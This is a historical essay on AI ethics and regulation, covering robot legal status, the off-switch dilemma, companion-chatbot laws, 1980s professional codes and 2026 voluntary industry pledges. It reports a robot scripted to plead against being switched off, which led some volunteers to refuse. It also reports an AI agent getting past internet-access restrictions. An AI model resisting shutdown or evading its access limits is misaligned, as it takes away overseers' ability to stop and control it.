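Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist, approached the subject through the law. His article "Frankenstein Unbound" (1981) began with the threats that powerful AI might pose, then asked which existing legal category would suit an intelligent machine, considering a range from an ordinary product to an agent acting for someone else. The table applies general legal principles to one case, a household robot that spills boiling water on a guest.

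| The robot's legal category | Who answers for the guest's burns |
|---|---|
| Product | The manufacturer, if a defect caused the accident |
| Dangerous animal | The keeper, even if he was careful |
| Slave | The master, who in Roman law could hand over the slave instead of paying |
| Child, or adult of diminished capacity | The robot, as far as it understood what it was doing, and perhaps a guardian who supervised it badly |
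| Agent | The person it was working for, if serving tea was part of its job, and perhaps the robot as well |

The categories further down the table assume a more capable machine and place more responsibility on it. This disadvantages the guest, because the robot has no money. Roman law partly solved this problem by allowing a master to give a slave a fund to manage, which creditors could claim against. An owner could similarly set aside a fund for his robot, but compulsory insurance would protect the guest just as well without changing the robot's status.

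According to Harris, Lehman-Wilzig did not express moral concern for the machines, though he asked whether shooting one might count as murder. Marshal Willick, a practising lawyer, went further in AI Magazine in 1983. He predicted that "computers will be acknowledged as persons", perhaps soon, and cited the law's treatment of slaves, children, fetuses, the dead and corporations. He wrote that treating a machine differently might be "mere prejudice" once it duplicated human abilities perfectly. Robert Freitas, also a lawyer, wrote in Student Lawyer in 1985 that robots were still property without rights or duties. He expected disputes over liability to change this and to raise questions of "robot liberation".

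Willick's precedents rest on two different reasons for granting legal status. The law freed slaves because they were people it had wronged. It treats a corporation as a person because this is convenient for owning property and signing contracts, and a court can dissolve one without worrying that it will suffer. A computer could gain the kind of status a corporation has without being conscious. In 1992 the law professor Lawrence Solum asked separately whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it should have constitutional rights for its own sake.

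### The right to live and the off switch

Only rights of the second sort would seriously restrict an operator. Harris quotes *Machines Who Think*, where McCorduck writes that people had always counted on being able to pull the plug on an unruly machine, but that if it was intelligent they would face "a moral dilemma in pulling that plug".

Suppose an operator notices a program behaving strangely and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it is about to do serious damage. If the program is property, he stops it, loses an hour's work and investigates. If it is a person and stopping it means killing it, nine times out of ten he would be killing someone harmless. He would want more evidence, and the program would keep running while he collected it. A legal hearing would lengthen the delay. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted three days, so a court that took a week to authorise a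 shutdown would have acted after it was over.

Much of this conflict disappears if stopping a program does not destroy it. An operator who keeps a copy of the program and its memory can stop it at once and restart it later, much as a health officer can quarantine a traveller before knowing whether he is infected. The operator's duty would then be to preserve the files and review the case. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But a stored copy of a dangerous program is still dangerous, and if the program had a right to liberty as well as life, someone would have to decide how long the operator could keep it switched off.

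People can feel the dilemma long before any machine deserves such rights. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid robot after working with it. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of those 43, 13 refused, and the other 30 took about twice as long as people whose robot made no objection. The plea was a recorded script, and the robot felt no fear, just as ELIZA felt no sympathy. A designer who wants people to be able to stop a machine quickly therefore has a reason to follow Shneiderman's advice, whether or not machines can be conscious.

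### Disclosure and companionship

European law now allows human-like design but requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies to build this notice into systems that interact directly with people. The notice must be clear and appear by the start of the interaction. Companies can omit it when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems that detect or investigate crime are exempt.

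Disclosure protects someone who mistakes a chatbot for a bank employee. It would have done little for Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew what ELIZA was and wanted to talk to it anyway. Turkle's subjects also knew they were dealing with machines, which shows that people can become attached to a machine without being deceived about what it is.

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, directly address users' attachment. Besides disclosure, the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave the conversation, and a guardian's consent before children used a service for emotional companionship. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence, and a human would have to take over if a user spoke of suicide. Before the final rules took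 effect, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable custom human-like agents, the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026.

However, a company has to analyse its users' most private conversations to detect dependence. ELIZA's users accused Weizenbaum of spying when he proposed something much less intrusive. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, relies more on reminders. If the operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must say at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

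Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. This last finding is a correlation, so it does not show that a less human-like chatbot would have affected them less.

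The participants spent only three and a half hours with the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about people who use one for hours every day. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Either way, a two-hour reminder would never reach a lonely user who talks to the chatbot for twenty minutes every night and tells nobody else how he is.

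## Who was to enforce the rules, and what later work took from them

In the 1980s no regulator had the power to fine companies over AI products as such, so people who proposed rules for AI had to rely on professional societies, employers, certifying bodies, courts or researchers' own consciences to enforce them. The debate that produced the rules had largely died down by the early 1990s. Later researchers and lawmakers took some of its ideas from works they cited, and arrived at others apparently without knowing that anyone had proposed them before.

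### Codes for computer professionals

Engineers had been writing codes of conduct since at least 1912, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted its first, as Müller notes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society for computer scientists, issued guidelines in 1966 and a code in 1972. In 1968 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker called for a Hippocratic oath for all scientists. The 1985 anthology in which Johnson and Snapper reprinted Moor's article on computer decisions opens with eight pieces on the subject. According to Joho the Blog, six of them only print the codes of computing societies.

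The philosopher John Ladd wrote one of the other two, and its title calls the quest for a code of ethics "an intellectual and moral confusion". As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015) explains, he thought such codes confuse ethics with law-making. Ethics consists of deliberation and argument, which nobody can settle by a vote. A professional society that writes rules and punishes members for breaking them is making law. If a programmer reports a test result honestly only because his professional society would expel him for lying, he hasn't shown that he knows why lying is wrong. Ladd also warned that codes make people complacent, because someone who has broken no rule may think he has nothing more to consider. They also draw attention to individual conduct and away from the whole profession's effects on society.

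Much of this depends on the word "ethics". A professional society can have good reasons to set minimum standards and expel members who fall below them, whatever it calls the document. Ladd's point about the profession as a whole is more serious for AI, because an engineer could follow every rule about honesty, competence and confidentiality while building a launch-on-warning system.

Expulsion was also a weak threat, because programmers needed no licence and could keep their jobs after losing their membership. In Britain, by contrast, the Law Society had statutory disciplinary powers over solicitors. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries had won an exemption from licensing rules for engineers, and suggests that this may have influenced computer science.

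In October 1992, ACM adopted a code that moved some way towards Ladd's position (ACM, 1992). It contains 24 imperatives worded as personal responsibilities and acknowledges that following them is "largely a voluntary matter", although ACM may end the membership of someone guilty of gross misconduct. Deborah Johnson, who had co-edited the 1985 anthology, served on the task force that wrote the code. In an article on how to use it, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain that professions traditionally adopted codes partly to persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves, which required some way to deter misconduct.

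Suppose a programmer finds that a program for setting drug doses sometimes doubles them, and her manager tells her to release it anyway. Under the 1992 ACM code, she must report the danger. If her superiors do nothing, she may have to "blow the whistle", after carefully assessing the risk and preferably asking other professionals for advice. A contract or a law may oblige her to carry on, but her own ethical judgement should be the final guide, and she is responsible for the consequences either way. The code does not protect her from being dismissed. ACM can at most expel the manager, and only if he is a member.

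Earlier codes had tended to neglect employers, so the task force tried to reach them through a separate set of duties for members who lead organisations. Under the code, these leaders should tell their staff about the dangers of "oversimplified models" and about how unlikely it is that anyone can design for every possible operating condition. Smith and Parnas had made both points in 1985. The code names neither man and does not mention AI.

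### An association of AI companies

In *Raising the Standards of AI Products* (1985), Alan Bundy of Edinburgh's AI department and Richard Clutterbuck of the School of Social Sciences at Sussex wanted to discipline companies as well as individuals. They feared that "charlatans and incompetents" would exploit the fashion for AI, and that customers would give up on the field when the products failed, as had happened with machine translation. They proposed that responsible companies form an international association and let members advertise that they belonged to it.

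Each company would have to give its customers an accurate description of:

1. what the product does, how reliable it is and what it cannot do
2. its known bugs
3. what happens if it fails
4. how much input it needs from the user, and at what cost
5. the skill and knowledge the user needs
6. the hardware, software, time and memory it requires
7. the maintenance it needs, and the cost
8. any social, economic or legal implications that the company can assess.

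Suppose a company advertises a program that understands any question in English, and a customer finds that it can handle only slight variations on the salesman's demonstration. The customer could complain to the association's panel. If the complaint seemed to have merit, the panel would hire academics to investigate the disputed points. The company would probably argue about what "understands" means. Bundy and Clutterbuck expected this, so they did not try to write a precise rule for every claim. The panel would ask what was reasonable given the state of the art, publish its reasons, and gradually build up precedents. If it found against the company, it could order compensation, issue a public rebuke or expel the company.

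The panel would wait for complaints because small companies could not afford inspections and AI experts were scarce and expensive. This was sensible in 1985, when many customers were AI researchers who could work out what was wrong with a product. Anyone with a legitimate interest could complain, but the arrangement would have been much less useful to a patient or a loan applicant, who would have trouble proving anything about a program they had never seen.

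Bundy and Clutterbuck also considered product standards like those behind the British "kite mark", but thought them unsuitable for most AI products because the products differed too much from one another. The certificate Michie and Johnston had imagined a year earlier faced the same obstacle. British law already punished false descriptions and let buyers sue over defective goods, so the association would deal mainly with conduct that was legal but unreasonable.

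They worried that the association might become a club for protecting its members from dissatisfied customers. If it did, they said, more principled companies could set up a rival. They hoped the association might later gain legal powers, such as the right to license companies. Because a licensing monopoly would remove the safeguard of a rival, they wanted it to come with new rights for customers and excluded companies.

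The largest gap, which they acknowledged, was that neither peer review for academics nor the proposed association for companies covered governments or the armed forces. The Pentagon was paying for much of the decade's most ambitious AI work.

| Enforcer | Who could face a sanction | Strongest sanction | In place in 1985? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing society | Its own members | Expulsion | Yes |
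| Employer | Its own staff | Dismissal | Yes |
| Bundy and Clutterbuck's association | Member companies | Expulsion, with compensation for the customer | Proposed |
| Michie and Johnston's certifying authority | Makers and operators of opaque systems | Refusal of a certificate | Proposed |
| Court | Anyone successfully sued | Damages or an order to stop | Yes |
| Person who refuses the work | Nobody | Loss of that person's labour | Yes |

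Courts were the only existing bodies that could compel a company or a government to do anything. But the family of Robert Williams, the Ford worker, could sue only after a machine had killed him, and the court that heard the challenge to launch on warning declined to rule on it. Parnas's resignation publicised his arguments about missile defence, but the programme continued. Only the proposed certifying authority could have stopped a dangerous system before anyone used it, and nobody had worked out how it would test one.

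### Thirty years of the New York Times

The British social scientist Perri 6 wrote in *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001) that there had been a major debate about the ethics of AI a generation earlier, and that interest in it "waned from the late 1980s". Newspaper coverage supports his dating.

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. An article counted as expressing a concern if at least one worker marked it in at least one paragraph. The researchers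 calculated the share of AI articles that expressed each concern in each year.

Coverage of AI fell from 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988. In the last years of the study, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control was more than three times its level in the 1980s. The number of such articles rose even faster, because AI coverage had also grown.

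This trend is based on small numbers, since workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average. Counting a paragraph on the basis of one worker's vote also produced some false positives. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, 81 per cent of the marked paragraphs expressed it. If the same rate held for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 were correct.

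The study's definition of losing control is also narrower than the one most writers of the 1980s had in mind. Its examples are Skynet, the murderous network in the Terminator films, and the film *Ex Machina*. A report about operators who no longer understood their power station would not have counted unless it mentioned AI or robots. Because the data begin in 1986, they leave out the years when Michie and Johnston, LaChat's predecessors and the critics of launch on warning did much of their writing. The study is good evidence that public interest in AI fell and returned, but weaker evidence of which dangers people worried about.

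### Why interest waned

The obvious explanation for the decline in debate is a shortage of money. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), a panel discussion held in 1984, described "deep unease" among experienced researchers at the height of the commercial boom. Drew McDermott of Yale imagined the Pentagon's programme and the new companies failing, funding disappearing, and everyone hurriedly renaming their projects. In 1989 the Pentagon dropped its plan for a self-driving battlefield "smart truck", American Heritage reports. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes AI as a field that has repeatedly gone from promise to "winter", a period of pessimism and low funding. With fewer new products, people had less reason to argue about what AI should be allowed to do.

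The end of the Cold War came too late to have started the decline, since coverage was already falling in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall opened and four before the Soviet Union broke up. But the end of the Cold War does help explain why people stopped discussing missile defence. Fast and Horvitz list "space weapons" among the subjects most closely associated with AI between 1986 and 1989, but not in their samples for later periods.

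People who cared about computer ethics also turned to privacy and computer networks. In the 1985 anthology, four of the seven pieces on privacy and security were general introductions to the idea of privacy, which suggests that many readers still needed one. ACM's 1992 code deals with privacy at length and covers viruses and unauthorised access to networks. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had campaigned against launch on warning, became better known in the 1990s for its work on privacy and the internet. This shift would have drawn attention away from AI even if research funding had continued, though it may have happened partly because AI had less to offer.

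In *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II* (2001), Perri 6 explained fears of technology using an approach he called "neo-Durkheimian", after the sociologist Émile Durkheim. On this view, what people fear in a technology reflects how their own institutions are organised. For example, a civil servant used to clear lines of authority might worry about a machine that nobody had authorised, and a small protest group about one that served the powerful. He considered the takeover by intelligent machines an enduring myth, which Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had recently revived.

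If he was right, fear of AI should have survived the funding cuts, because the cuts did not change the institutions people belonged to. Some evidence supports this. In the Times, AI was most strongly associated with science fiction in the early 1990s, when coverage of AI was approaching its low point. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, also write that ethical concern subsided among computer scientists during the AI winter and was left mostly to novelists, philosophers and social scientists.

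They cannot test that account very well with their own data. They counted words such as "ethics", "privacy" and "security" in the titles of 110,108 papers, but left out "control" because in robotics it usually refers to ordinary control systems. They would therefore have missed a paper called "Keeping Control of Intelligent Machines", but might have counted one on password security.

Perri 6's approach is better at explaining why the fear lasted than why professionals stopped discussing it when they did. Falling investment fits that timing best. But professionals also continued parts of the debate under other names, much as McDermott had expected researchers to rename their projects. Psychologists went on studying operators who rely too much on automation, factory engineers revised their robot standards, and European lawyers extended the French rule on automated decisions. After about 1990,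 someone working on one of these problems had little reason to read about the others.

### The question returns to the field

In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), organised a panel to study AI's long-term future. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, wrote that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, but wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

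The AAAI panel's answer was close to that of the group at Villa Serbelloni in 1972, which also recommended research and postponed everything else. Margaret Boden, a member of the panel, could have known this, because she had described the 1972 meeting in her history of AI. Bundy and Clutterbuck had also thanked her for comments on their 1985 paper. Another member, Oren Etzioni, had tried to make part of Asimov's first law precise. The AAAI study had a more visible sequel than the Serbelloni meeting. In 2014 Horvitz founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which commissions regular reports on AI and society.

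It also affected the coverage that Horvitz later measured. The rise in AI articles began after a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, and the examples of loss of control that Fast and Horvitz quote include a 2009 report about computer scientists debating limits on research. Fast and Horvitz also based their list of hopes and concerns partly on the AAAI study. Their figures therefore include some of the publicity that the field's own discussion created. A separate test on Reddit posts found a similar trend between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one newspaper.

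Powell sees a parallel between the Serbelloni group and researchers today who focus on human-level AI and neglect harms that may come sooner. The criticism applies only partly to the AAAI panel, because one of its three groups studied near-term disruption and another studied ethical and legal problems.

### Ideas with a paper trail

Good's argument is the easiest to trace in later work. Vinge discussed it in his 1993 essay on the singularity. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the word "singularity" from Vinge. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was one of the first organisations to work on keeping superintelligent machines safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted Good's 1965 passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), as Chalmers had in 2010, so Vinge was an important source for the argument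 but not the only one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes an older source, Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose people put into a machine.

Some of Michie's ideas also reached later researchers through citation. In 1988 he proposed a demanding standard for machine learning that he called "ultra-strong". A program meets it if people who study what the program has learned then perform better than people who study only the same data. Michie's former student Stephen Muggleton and his colleagues tested this in 2018 with rules that a program had learned about family relationships. Participants could not work out the relationship from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. The test provided the kind of measurement that Michie and Johnston's certificate had lacked, though the rules were far simpler than anything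 in a power station.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses a term from Bainbridge's field, "automation bias", for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and other users of automated aids, introduced the term in the 1990s. Its use in the Act suggests that the field had some influence on European law. But this is weaker evidence than a citation, since legislators do not list their sources and the idea of human intervention also reached them through data protection law. The Act leaves out Bainbridge's most practical remedy, which was for operators to practise doing the work without the machine. It requires only that organisations assign oversight to people with suitable training.

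Weizenbaum has an institute named after him in Berlin. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* applies his criticism to the excitement that followed ChatGPT. A quarter of a century after he analysed Asimov's laws, Roger Clarke wrote a series on responsible AI. One article in it covers self-regulation, and another, *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (Clarke, 2019), covers the other ways to regulate AI.

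### Ideas that people had twice

The Serbelloni group had worried about systems too complex to understand and proposed programs that would understand other programs. Both ideas resemble AI safety research in the 2020s, in which researchers use language models to explain parts of other language models. But Cordell Green's outline of the meeting was unpublished, and Powell found it in an archive. Unless one of the participants passed the ideas on, later researchers thought of them independently.

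Bundy and Clutterbuck's paper had been in print since 1985. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. They cited data sheets for electronic components as a precedent. Article 13 of the AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to describe their capabilities and limitations, the computing resources they need and their maintenance, which covers much of the 1985 list. The resemblance doesn't show borrowing, because anyone who adapts a good instruction manual to software will produce a similar list. Still, the field took more than thirty years to adopt a rule that two of its members had written out in full.

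Shneiderman's advice against machines that pretend to be people also reappeared in 2010, when a group convened by two British research councils drew up five principles of robotics. One principle is that designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users and should make clear that it is a machine. The group discussed Asimov in its commentary but did not mention Shneiderman.

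Even the people who built a new field on these questions had trouble recognizing the earlier work. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop, who had taken part in the panel on the "dark ages", wrote in AI Magazine in 1987 that perhaps people needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". Researchers published a special journal issue under that name in 2006 and a collection of essays in 2011. Hospitals had been testing diagnostic programs since the early 1970s, but *Machine ethics*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the field, explains the shortage of older sources by claiming that AI of any form was "nonexistent" before the twenty-first century.

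### Voluntary restraint in 2026

AI companies have again promised to regulate themselves, but the incentives are less favourable than those Bundy and Clutterbuck described. The two thought that companies in a young market would support one another's standards, because each success brought in customers for everyone and each failure drove customers away.

Suppose two companies each earn £10 million if both keep to high standards. If only one cuts corners, it earns £12 million and the other earns £6 million. If both do, they earn £7 million each. Each company therefore earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does. An association can change this by expelling companies that cut corners. If membership is worth £3 million, a company that cuts corners alone ends up with £9 million instead of £10 million. If both cut corners, each ends up with £4 million instead of the £6 million it would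 have earned by keeping to high standards. Now suppose the first company to build a much more powerful model can expect £20 million. Losing a £3 million membership would no longer deter companies from cutting corners to get there first.

Anthropic's safety policy shows the effect of this kind of competition. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. There is a serious argument for the change, which Drexler had made in the 1980s: if one side stops, the lead passes to whoever continues. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, when they would have the most reason to rush ahead despite a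 danger.

Companies have still stopped work on their own initiative. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing training and other tool-based uses of its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the public release of its next model. These decisions probably cost OpenAI a good deal, so companies do sometimes restrain themselves at their own expense. But OpenAI acted after a failure, and it alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

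Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to check. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Bundy and Clutterbuck had rejected active inspection because it was expensive, experts were scarce and standards were hard to set in so young a field. They wrote that the association could become more active if this changed, and the companies can now at least afford inspection. It is less clear what an embedded evaluator could do if a company ignored his findings, since the company could ask him to leave unless a contract or a law prevented it.

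On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord is weaker in one respect than the association proposed in 1985, whose members would have had to sign a contract to pay any compensation the panel ordered.

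The public may not trust companies to supervise themselves. *UK report (& survey): "Morals for Robots and Cyborgs"*, a press account of research by Perri 6 for the computer company Bull, describes an old survey in which 25 per cent of respondents would trust academics most to monitor such technology and 14 per cent would trust the computer industry. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A law could impose the same penalty on every company that cut corners, so that a cautious company would not have to rely on its competitors' promises.
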